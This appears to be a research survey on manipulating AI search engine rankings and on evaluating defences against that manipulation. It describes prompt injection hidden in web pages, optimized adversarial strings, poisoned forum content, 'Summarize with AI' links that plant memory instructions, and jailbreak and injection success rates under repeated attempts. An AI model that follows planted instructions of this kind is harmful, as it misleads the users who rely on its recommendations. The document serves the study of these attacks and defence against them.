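# Manipulating AI search rankings: adaptive attackers, defences and the limits of fixed tests

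## How do AI search engines rank sources, and how are they manipulated?

An AI search engine retrieves web pages or product listings and uses a language model to rank them or write an answer citing them. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Perplexity and Baidu's Wenxin all work this way. Instead of the list of links that a conventional search engine returns, the user gets a few paragraphs that name a handful of products or cite a handful of pages, and may never visit the sources. Publishers therefore have a reason to edit their content with the language model in mind.

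That editing is called generative engine optimization, or GEO. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* to help website owners who feared losing traffic. They proposed nine styles of rewriting, including a more authoritative tone, simpler language, and added statistics, citations or quotations. To test a style, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for a query, with one rewritten, and measured how much of the answer drew on the rewritten page. The best style, added quotations, raised that page's share from 19.3% to 27.2% on a measure that gives early sentences more weight. This relative increase is the source of the claim that GEO lifts visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, objects that marketers turned the figure into a general promise, although it holds only for a page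 already among the five results.

GEO can be honest or manipulative. Ranking manipulation means changing content to get it a place in the ranking or answer that its value to the user does not justify.

### One query from start to finish

An AI search engine may answer a query such as "best budget blender" without searching the web. In one audit that Martinez cites, ChatGPT skipped the search in 57.8% of runs. When that happens, the answer comes from what the model learned in training, so a seller cannot affect it by editing a page today.

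If a search does run, a language model usually turns the question into several narrower ones, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for site owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The blender query might likewise produce searches for "blenders under $50" and "quiet blender reviews". For each search, an index returns candidate pages, such as manufacturers' sites, shop listings, magazine tests and forum threads. Google finds these with its ordinary search index and ranking systems, so a blender maker can influence the results in the usual ways, by letting Google's crawler reach the page, covering what buyers ask about, and supplying product data through a merchant feed. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* also describes a switch, then in testing,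 that lets owners keep a site out of the AI answers altogether. The maker doesn't see the fan-out searches or the full list of candidates.

Reranking comes next. The search may return far more pages than the final answer can use, so a second model scores how well each page fits the query and passes on only the best few. Some systems give a language model every product description in a single prompt and have it output a ranked list. Because an answer cites only a few documents, a page's inclusion among them largely determines whether anyone sees it, as Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. The blender maker can change the words that the reranker scores, but cannot see the score or change rival pages.

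In the last stage, a language model receives the query and the remaining pages and writes an answer with citations. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, tried to separate the factors that raise a product's ranking at this stage. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories and asked models for recommendations, with the pages in random order. They then swapped the names, so that one brand's page text described another brand's product. Brand name, page text and position in the prompt all affected the ranking, but their relative weight varied greatly between models. Of the three, page text is the one a publisher can change quickly.

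Martinez puts the stages together in a simple product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(page retrieved, given a search) × Pr(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI search engine runs a search for 80% of questions, the search retrieves the blender page 10% of the time, and the model cites the page in half of those cases. The page then appears in 4% of answers. If the maker rewrites the page, the citation rate might rise to 60% while retrieval falls to 8%, because the new wording matches fewer searches. The page would then appear in 3.84% of answers, down from 4%. Many experiments on manipulation give the page directly to the model, so they would record this rewrite as a success.

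### Four kinds of manipulation

A seller can address the model directly through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page that the language model treats as an instruction when it retrieves the page, such as a line telling it to put one blender first. This works because the model receives its instructions and the retrieved data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) built web pages for invented cameras and hid an instruction on some of them in tiny white type. When Bing Copilot had to choose between such a camera and real ones from established brands, it recommended the invented one in 59.4% of runs with the injection and 34.0% without. An injection need not make any false claim about the product, but it leaves text on the page that no shopper would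 expect, so manipulators hide it. In some cases, greeting the model by name and praising the product was enough, without any command, which makes the injection harder to spot.

Another way to manipulate rankings is to add a machine-optimized string to a product's listing. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, wrote a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked the open model Llama-2 for an affordable one. Their target cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. They added a row of placeholder symbols to its listing, and a program replaced them one at a time, using the model's gradients to find replacements that made the model more likely to begin its answer with the target's name. Within 100 rounds, the machine went from being absent from the recommendations to being listed first. When they shuffled the order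 of the catalogue, the string helped in only about 40% of trials. It helped more often once they also shuffled the order during optimization. The finished string is gibberish and makes no claims about the product. A filter can detect such text by its high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, so later optimizers trade some ranking power for readable wording.

Persuasive or authoritative rewriting leaves no odd text. The blender maker asks a language model to rewrite the listing in an expert's voice, with figures and quotations near the top. A change of tone can keep every fact intact, but asking for statistics may lead the model to invent them, and Martinez notes that the original GEO experiments had no strong check on whether the added material was true. Some attacks tested in *SCI-Defense* (2026), a paper on manipulated product rankings, append a step-by-step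 analysis that ends by choosing the target product. Others append first-person testimonials that compare the product favourably with its rivals, and these read like ordinary reviews even when the customer is invented.

A manipulator does not need to own the page that an AI search engine retrieves. Anyone can comment on Reddit or edit a wiki, and AI search engines draw heavily on such pages. Planting text there is a form of corpus poisoning, which means adding pages or passages to the material a system retrieves in order to change its answers. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied systems that run many searches and write a long report. They found that related questions kept leading to the same few user-written pages. They then altered the search results before the system received them, without changing the live web.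 In one case they added one sentence about an invented restaurant to the excerpt of a Reddit post, and the report recommended the restaurant and cited Reddit.

Some vendors sell planting as a service. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two promotional articles for a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and followed the accounts that published them. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese content platforms, with 466,357 articles that the researchers infer to be paid promotion. The typical article ranks the products in a category and puts the client first. Tang and colleagues found the network's articles among the citations of all nine assistants they queried, including Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, although Google tells site owners that inauthentic mentions are less helpful than they might seem. Each article reads as ordinary writing. Often the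 false part is its claim to be independent, which nobody can detect from the text of one page. The researchers recognized the network because its accounts promoted several clients, copied one another's titles, or wrote about the same obscure brand within a day of each other.

### Where optimization ends

Researchers agree that hidden commands are manipulation, but they disagree about rewriting a page to make it more visible. Aggarwal and colleagues offered their rewriting styles as a way for small businesses to survive. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents automated rewriting as cooperative, because pages in its tests gained visibility without making the engine less useful. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) call ten such styles "white-hat" but score them as ranking manipulation, alongside gibberish strings. Kumar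 and Lakkaraju describe even a vendor's use of such strings as "not malicious in intent", though their own string led the model to recommend a $199 machine to a shopper who had asked for an inexpensive one.

One way to distinguish optimization from manipulation is by purpose. Li and colleagues write that the two "differ in intent rather than mechanism". *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) similarly treats honest rewriting and adversarial text as two lines of work with different intents, both of which change only the page's wording. Google also defines several kinds of spam by the publisher's purpose. Li and colleagues credit their formula to Martinez, whose own position is somewhat different. He agrees that optimization and manipulation share a channel, but he distinguishes them by limits on the edit. He asks whether the facts and qualifications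 survive, whether the statistics and reviews are genuine, whether the page informs the reader without slipping commands to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial interest and treats competitors fairly.

Martinez's tests are more useful to a defender than a test of motive, which nobody can check, because someone can at least try to check a statistic. But they may not separate honest pages from manipulative ones. Suppose two blender pages have the same true test results, the same citations and the same confident tone. One publisher wrote the page that way because buyers need the information. The other used a program to add whatever the engine tends to cite, so that a mediocre blender would rank above better ones. Both pages may pass all four tests. Fact-checking would find nothing wrong with either, and a filter that penalizes statistics and citations would also penalize the honest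 page, because good writing uses them too. Nor can a defender compare the ranking with a correct one, because, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, someone who sees only the manipulated pages does not know what the correct order would have been.

Researchers usually get round this by labelling pages according to their history. Li and colleagues trained a reranker to place a rewritten copy of a page below both the original and another relevant page. Their training set contains no honest pages rewritten in the same way, so the reranker can learn to detect rewriting without learning anything about intent. It may therefore also demote an honest shop that uses the same software. The engine's own rules also affect what publishers do. In *E-GEO* (2025), a study of product listings, automated optimization moved towards non-manipulative prose once the engine's prompt included a clause flagging questionable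 content.

### Terms for testing a defence

To protect its rankings, a shopping platform needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Those resources are the *attack budget*, the number of queries, edits, pages or hours of computing that the attacker may use. For someone selling a blender, the budget might be one listing and 200 trial queries. *SCI-Defense* assumes an attacker who controls a single listing, usually one of ten, and can rewrite it or add to it, but cannot change the other listings, the shopper's query or the ranker. The attacker can test texts on a ranker and see the results, but does not know the defence. The attack succeeds if the listing enters the top few places. The vendors whom Tang and colleagues traced fall outside this model because they write many pages on platforms that belong to others,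 so a defence's good result against a single seller gives little assurance that it would stop them.

*White-box* attackers can inspect the model's weights. For example, a blender seller who knows that the platform runs an open model can download it and compute on it directly. *Black-box* attackers can at most submit inputs and see outputs. A seller in this position can edit the listing, ask the shopping assistant for a blender and check where the product ranks. Even white-box attackers may not know everything about the system. Nimase and colleagues assume that a seller with the weights does not know the exact prompt in which the platform wraps the listings.

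The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or targets for which the attacker reaches the stated goal. If 100 sellers edit their blender listings and 30 reach first place, the rate is 30%. If the goal is the top three, the same edits might have a 55% success rate. Studies use different goals, so their rates are rarely comparable. Nestaas and colleagues count recommendations and citations separately. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: the planted text reached the system, the report cited the page, and the report named the product.

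The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest content that a defence wrongly flags or demotes. Nimase and colleagues compare filters at a rate of 6%. At that rate, a filter would wrongly flag 60 of 1,000 honest blender listings. If it also caught 40 of 50 manipulated listings, 60 of the 100 flagged listings would be honest. *Residual gain* is the ranking improvement that an attack keeps after the defence has removed what it catches. Nimase and colleagues divide the number of places gained by the largest possible gain, so a blender that climbs from eighth to second among ten scores 6/9, or about 0.67. If the filter catches half of such edits and restores the original text, the average residual gain is about 0.33.

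*Static evaluation* tests a defence on a fixed set of attacks that weren't designed against it. The platform collects known tricks from published papers, runs them against its blender filter and reports how many the filter stopped. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the particular defence being tested. For example, a seller learns that the filter penalizes superlatives, drops them, and keeps changing the listing until it passes and still ranks first. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output by more than a stated amount. For the blender ranking, it might guarantee that a seller who controls one listing in ten can't raise that listing by more than one place, whatever its wording.

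## How have manipulators and search engines responded to each other so far?

People were manipulating web search long before language models wrote the answers. Search engines ranked pages by measurable features of good pages, and manipulators learned to fake those features. The engines then discounted the fakes or measured something else, and the manipulators adjusted. Much of this history applies to AI search engines, because many of them get their candidate pages from a conventional search engine.

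### Classical web search

Early engines ranked a page largely by how often the query's words appeared in it. Keyword stuffing exploits this by repeating likely search terms or listing every city where a business hopes to rank. Engines responded by looking for text that ordinary writers do not produce. *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes one such test, adapted from a 2006 paper on spam detection. The test flags a page that contains at least ten trending search terms and belongs to a site with at least 100 spam pages. Manipulators then hid their promotions in normal prose. In what Chen and colleagues call semantic confusion, a spammer copies a legitimate article and inserts an advertisement for something illicit, so most of the words on the page look innocent.

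PageRank, the score on which Larry Page and Sergey Brin built Google in 1998, relies on something harder to fake, the links from other people's pages. It counts each link as a vote for the page it points to, weighted by the score of the linking page:

score(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(q)/links(q)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, links(q) is the number of links on q, and d is usually 0.85. The first term gives every page a small score even if nobody links to it, and link farms exploit this. Suppose a manipulator sets up 1,000 pages that each link only to a shop. Each farm page has a score of (1 − d)/N and passes on 85% of it. The shop then scores 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times as much as a page with no incoming links.

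In 2004 Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed a remedy called TrustRank, which changes only the first term. People choose trustworthy sites by hand, and only those sites receive a starting score. The farm pages start at zero, so even a thousand of them pass on nothing, and the manipulator needs a link from the trusted part of the web.

Manipulators found several ways to get links, and Google's current spam policy gives many of them as examples, including paying for links, sending a product to a reviewer in exchange for a link, leaving links in forum comments, and buying the lapsed domain of an elementary school to publish casino pages on it. Google allows paid links if sellers label them in the page's code so that they carry no ranking credit, and treats unlabelled ones as spam. Some manipulators also exploited security holes in reputable sites to forward visitors to their own pages.

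Cloaking exploits a search engine's reliance on its own crawler. A web server can recognise a request from Google's crawler and send it an article about travel destinations, while sending human visitors a page selling discount drugs. One defence is to fetch each page twice, once as the crawler and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the copies. Chen and colleagues used this method to find cloaked pages. However, a manipulator can make the deception depend on how the visitor arrived. Google describes hacked pages that redirect people who click through from its search results but behave normally for anyone who enters the address directly, including an inspector checking the page.

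Content farms exploited the way engines match pages to queries by publishing huge numbers of cheap articles, one for nearly every question people typed. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality sites, and said the update, which became known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Manipulators also exploited the judging of whole sites. Google generally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its domain, so they placed their pages on respected domains, for example by putting sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site. Google now has reviewers look for sections of sites used this way. It may penalize these sections outside the European Economic Area, while inside the area it may instead rank them separately from the host site.

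Language models then removed most of the cost of writing. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) listed cheap content farms and simulated users that generate fake clicks among the likely ways to manipulate search with these models. Google's rule against "scaled content abuse" covers mass-produced pages of little value however the publisher makes them, and names generative AI as one of the tools.

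None of these responses ended the manipulation they addressed, and Google's policy still lists all four techniques. But they did make manipulation harder, since repeating a word is easy and getting a link from a trusted site takes money, effort or a break-in.

### Old spam in AI search engines

Chen and colleagues tested whether pages that had used such techniques to get into Google's results would also get into AI answers. They searched Google for 11,800 terms, 2,499 related to illegal goods and services and 9,301 from Google's lists of trending searches, and saved the top 50 results for each. That is at most 590,000 results, although the paper reports collecting over 500 million websites. Classifiers modelled on earlier research picked out 1,602 spam pages, each paired with the query that had found it. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the classifiers were right about 91% of the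 time. The researchers kept 200 pairs for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, semantic confusion and redirection.

They then put the 1,000 queries to nine AI search engines, three times each. Four were commercial (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo), and five were open-source programs that the researchers ran themselves. They left out Google's AI Overviews because its availability was limited and unstable.

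A spam page could fail at three points. The engine might answer without searching, which happened in 15.7% of cases on average. If it did search, the page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time. When the page was among the results, the final answer left it out 85.2% of the time. The share of attempts that got through is therefore

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022

or about two in a thousand, which gives the paper's headline figure of 99.78% blocked. The average conceals some variation. ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages. For Komo, the same multiplication gives 1.6% getting through, and 4.5% for semantic confusion alone.

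Some of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, so it could cite neither spam nor honest pages in response to them. It refused about three in ten of these queries because they broke its safety rules, and it mistook the rest for statements.

Rewording the user's question before a search also disrupted the spam. When the researchers sent the reworded queries back to Google, 98.16% no longer returned the spam page. Even when the rewording changed less than about a tenth of the text, the page appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewording takes few resources and is an effective countermeasure because spammers tune their pages to exact phrases.

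The way the pages were sampled could also explain part of the 99.78%. Every page in the benchmark had ranked in Google's top 50 for one exact phrase. Many legitimate pages chosen by the same rule would probably also drop out if somebody rephrased the query or used another index, but the experiment included none for comparison. The figure therefore combines real filtering with the ordinary difference between one search and another. The spammers had also built these pages to beat Google, so the figure applies to manipulators who had not yet responded to AI search.

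### Pages written for AI search engines

Chen and colleagues compared pages that ranked higher in AI search engines than in Google with pages that ranked lower. The text of the favoured pages was about 19% more fragmented. They also had about 19% more images and other media, and 15% more links to other pages on the same site. The researchers then turned these differences into tactics, as an attentive manipulator would.

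Researchers tested seven ways of manipulating AI search rankings, none of which used hidden instructions. One was to predict how the engine would reword a question and fill the page with those rewordings. The others were to halve the length of paragraphs, double the number of images, link the sites to one another, add a level of subheadings, stick closely to the product, and format the text as questions and answers.

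The researchers set up 450 small websites under a domain they controlled, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. Fifty sites used each tactic, fifty had unaltered text, and fifty used semantic confusion, which had been the most successful of the old techniques. The researchers asked each engine ten times to recommend products using only that domain. If the differences between the sites had not mattered, each group would have made up about one ninth (11.1%) of the appearances.

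| Share of test sites retrieved | Perplexity | Komo | Perplexica | GPT Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 7.3% | 8.3% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Semantic confusion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stuffed with reworded queries | 19.8% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 28.1% | 30.2% | 45.6% | 65.2% |

Shorter paragraphs did best on most engines, and stuffing with reworded queries usually came second, though on Perplexica unaltered sites did better than stuffed ones. The old technique gained almost nothing on any engine. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI search engines resist traditional spam but remain vulnerable to pages designed for them.

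The evidence for that vulnerability is weaker than it looks. Each percentage that the paper calls a success rate is a share of the test sites that appeared, so a large share can come from very few appearances. Perplexity's figures for final citations are all multiples of 12.5%, as they would be if there were eight citations in total. Shorter paragraphs accounted for 37.5%, perhaps three citations. Open WebUI's final answers cited none of the test sites, and ChatGPT and Gemini would not open them.

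The restriction to one domain matters even more, because the test sites competed only with one another and never had to be retrieved from the open web, where nearly all the old spam had failed. The researchers imposed it partly to avoid polluting real search results. The experiment therefore shows that engines favour some layouts when choosing among similar pages, but not how often a manipulator could get such a page into an ordinary answer. The most successful tactic, shortening every paragraph, is also not clearly manipulative, since it changes no facts and many readers would welcome it.

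### Invented rankings and hidden prompts

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, ran an experiment on the live web. He published an article on his own website claiming that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking, as he recounted in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. When some chatbots remarked that the article might be a joke, Germain edited it to get past that check, which took no technical skill and no access to the models.

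His page also had almost no competition, because few if any honest pages rank technology journalists by the number of hot dogs they can eat. A blender maker's page would compete with magazine tests, shop listings and rival manufacturers' pages. But companies were using much the same method in ordinary markets. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes firms that published articles naming themselves the best in their category, sometimes on their own websites, and found AI Overviews repeating the claim. Lily Ray, a search consultant, called the tactic "remarkably simple" and asked why Google's fact-checking did not catch it.

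Gizmodo's *You can hack ChatGPT to become the world's best anything* reported that Google had replaced the hot-dog claim with an answer saying that no prominent technology journalists were known for the sport, and that ChatGPT also seemed to have dropped the claim. Google may have corrected this one answer or improved its systems more generally. Alternatively, news coverage of the trick may have entered the search results and displaced the original page, since the AI Overview mentioned reports about fabricated blog posts when Gizmodo pressed for more. Most companies that call themselves the best in their field will not attract that kind of coverage.

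Other manipulators have targeted the user's own assistant. Microsoft (2026) reported on this practice on 10 February and called it "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already written into the address. The visitor expects a summary, but the prompt also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores this in its memory, the instruction can influence answers in later conversations.

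In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft's researchers counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for making them were available. This is one of the few counts of hidden instructions in commercial use, but it covers only attempts. It does not show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many later recommendations changed. It also leaves out instructions hidden in the text of ordinary web pages, the method that Nestaas and colleagues tested with invented cameras. The paid articles that Tang and colleagues traced are better evidence of an effect, because working assistants cited them.

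### Google's response in 2026

Google changed the opening of its spam policy on 15 May 2026. An earlier version defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's systems "in order to rank highly". The new definition covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The new wording suits AI answers better because a page can gain from being cited or paraphrased without ranking highly in any list.

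The press linked the change to Germain's experiment. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes it as part of an effort to police the problem that the BBC had exposed. Google gave a more modest explanation, telling Search Engine Roundtable that it wanted to make clear that its existing policies covered all of Google Search (*Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses*, 2026). The order of events fits the press's account but does not prove it.

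The new wording extends the policy to AI answers but gives little detail on which techniques count. The practices Google then describes come mostly from classical search, though some apply easily to AI answers. The ban on white text against a white background would cover most hidden instructions, and the rule on scaled content would cover mass-produced promotional articles. Persuasive writing is harder to classify. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a shop that expects people to search for the best and cheapest smartphone, and so claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones. A language model is likely to recommend the shop even if the claim is false. Classical search optimization treats matching the words of a query as good practice, so a rule against this would have to depend on whether the claim is true, which the engine would have to check.

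Google enforces the policy partly through "spam updates", which improve its automated detection. Its status dashboard lists updates beginning on 24 March, 24 June and 18 August 2026, each of which took less than three days to roll out. A fourth began on 24 September and took almost two weeks. The June update was the first after the change of wording. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google had not said whether it would enforce the rule on AI answers through a dedicated update or through its existing automated systems and manual reviews. The article adds that text planted in comments on community pages is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary advice.

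Google gave no more detail about the later updates. In its August notice, it wrote only that the update applied globally and to all languages. PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026) found no accompanying list of targets, blog post or new policy. Google also did not specify what the September update addressed. Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* lists headlines about Google using AI to find AI-generated spam and possibly issuing more manual penalties, so enforcement may have increased during the autumn.

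During the September update, some of the tools that publishers use to track their rankings stopped working properly. SEOmonitor, which sells such a tool, says many trackers showed sudden changes from 26 September that people searching on Google did not see. Search Engine Journal's *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days* (2026) reports that SEOmonitor blames incomplete and incorrect results that Google returned to automated searches. Google's policy forbids automated rank checking, but there is no evidence that it degraded the results on purpose. Either way, this would hinder honest publishers as much as manipulators, who need to see how each change to a page affects its position.

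### What goes unrecorded

All of the manipulation described here is known because somebody recognized it or admitted to it. Chen and colleagues could include only spam that their classifiers detected, using five techniques that researchers had described years earlier. Tang and colleagues found a network whose accounts copied one another's titles. Germain wrote about his own trick. A company that publishes one plausible but misleading product comparison and tells nobody would not appear in this evidence, and such companies may be the most successful manipulators.

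For the same reason, nobody can calculate what share of AI answers manipulators have influenced, or tell from a falling number of detected cases whether a defence is working. If an engine catches 1,000 manipulated pages one month and 500 a few months later, some manipulators may have given up, or they may have learned to avoid detection.

Search engines know which pages they demoted and why, but they publish little of this information. Google gave the share of queries affected by its 2011 change, but included no such figure in its dashboard notices for the 2026 spam updates. Some of this secrecy is justified because manipulators could use a detailed account of what Google detects to avoid detection. But outsiders are left to infer enforcement from changes in traffic. Diib, a website analytics company, compared 32,569 sites before and during the start of the September update. The median share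 of visits that came from unpaid Google search fell from 34% to 31%, and 10% of sites lost at least half their share, compared with 5% in the earlier period. Diib called this an early read and noted that it could not tell from the data which sites Google had identified as spam. A site might have lost visitors because Google demoted it, because a competitor improved, or because demand changed that week.

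Publishers know even less about AI answers. Search Engine Journal notes that no dashboard shows site owners whether an AI answer used, cited or passed over their site. A blender maker who loses a recommendation to a manipulated page may never find out, and so may never report it.

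## Why does a test with fixed attacks understate manipulation?

Developers cannot judge a search engine's defences by counting the cases those defences catch, so they have to attack the defences themselves. The easiest way is a static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of attacks, but these attacks usually succeed less often than a real manipulator's could. A manipulator can pick the attack that works best on a particular page, try again after a failure, and use attacks that the developers did not have when they built the defence.

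### Average and worst case

Suppose a shopping platform tests its filter with three known edits on the listings of four blender sellers, with these invented results:

| Edit | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Seller D | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rewrite | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | 50% |
| Invented testimonial | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | 25% |
| Hidden instruction | fails | fails | fails | fails | 0% |

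Three of the twelve tests succeed, so the static evaluation gives a success rate of 25%. A manipulator who had to use one edit for all four listings would choose the expert rewrite and succeed on two, or 50%. If each seller uses whichever edit works on their own listing, three of the four succeed, or 75%. The filter and the edits are the same in all three calculations.

To put this generally, let s(a, t) be 1 if attack a succeeds on target t and 0 if it fails. Let L be the list of attacks in the test, and B the set of all attacks within the attacker's budget. If B includes everything in L, then

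average over all a in L and all t of s(a, t)
≤ highest average over t that any single a in L reaches
≤ average over t of the best result from any a in L
≤ average over t of the best result from any a in B

The first inequality holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. The second holds because choosing an attack separately for each target cannot do worse than using one attack for all of them, and the third because extra options cannot lower the best result. A static evaluation usually reports the value on the top line, while a manipulator with enough time and skill achieves the value on the bottom line.

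Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, worked out how far apart the middle two lines can be. He was writing about image classifiers, but the argument applies to any defence. Suppose each of 100 attacks works on only one of 100 targets, and no two work on the same target. The best single attack succeeds on 1% of targets, but an attacker who tries them all succeeds on every target. Goodfellow recommended reporting the best result for each target, which he called attack bundling. This is still only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because nobody can run every possible attack.

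*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but not a worst case. It gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas someone who looks for it deliberately may find it quickly. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a system is secure, although a successful one proves that it has a weakness.

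The average is still the right figure if a platform wants to know what share of this month's manipulated listings its filter catches, provided it tests a representative sample of them. The average becomes misleading once sellers learn about the filter and change what they submit.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter stops 97% of manipulated listings, and a seller submits 50 different versions of the same listing. If each version has an independent 3% chance of getting through, all 50 fail with probability 0.97^50, so the chance of at least one success is

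1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. After 10 versions the chance is 26%, and after 23 it passes one half. To keep the chance after 50 versions down to 3%, the filter would have to stop about 99.94% of individual attempts.

Attempts also add up across sellers. If 10,000 sellers each try only once, a filter that stops 97% of attempts still lets through about 300 manipulated listings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes a similar point about language models in general, using test queries to forecast how risks grow with the scale of a model's deployment.

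The 78% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is seldom true of real attempts. Suppose the seller's 50 versions are really five sales pitches, each with ten nearly identical copies that pass or fail together. The seller then effectively has five attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. If every version contains a phrase that the filter always catches, the chance is zero.

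Differences between targets have a similar effect on the average. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success on half of all listings and no chance on the other half. The average for a single attempt is still 3%. After 50 attempts, the average chance of at least one success is only about 48%, and it can never exceed 50%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found such differences in data on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For each of 159 harmful requests, the success rate rose with the number of attempts roughly as the simple formula predicts. For most of the models, though, the average over all requests rose much more slowly, following

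−log(average success after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. The slow rise came from a small share of requests on which each attempt had only a tiny chance of working. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similarly slow approach to certainty from a theoretical model.

Published results for prompt injection show that repeated attempts are dangerous and that it is wrong to treat them as independent. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often injections succeeded within a given number of attempts. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column applies the simple formula to the single-attempt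 rate.

| Model | Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The measured rates are well below those the formula gives, either because the attempts resembled one another or because some scenarios were much harder than others. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even so, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 13 times as often as an attacker with one.

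Repeating an attack raises its chance of success only if the system already has a weakness. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

An attacker can use feedback from each failure to improve the next attempt. Suppose the blender seller's chance of success starts at 3% and rises by one percentage point after every rejection. Over ten attempts, the seller has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 26% if the chance stays at 3%.

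The percentage of attacks that succeed doesn't show how many environments an attacker can compromise, which matters when one success is enough. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. A rate of 1% could mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or on all 100 attempts in one environment out of 100.

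A score of zero needs similar care. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model would face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With 6,000 independent failed attacks, the limit would be about 0.05%. But this calculation assumes that future attackers will behave like the ones in the test. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found the result encouraging but warned that it gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

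### Defences fitted to known attacks

The developers of a defence can usually see the published attacks while they work. They may train a filter on them, adjust its threshold until it catches them, or build several filters and keep the one with the best score. Each of these makes the defence look better in the test than it is against new attacks.

Publishing only the best of several filters can, by itself, substantially inflate the reported detection rate. Suppose developers test 20 filters on the same 50 attacks, and each filter stops 90% of attacks in the long run. If the filters' errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one stops 49 or more of the 50. The developers could then honestly report a 98% detection rate for a filter that will let through one attack in ten.

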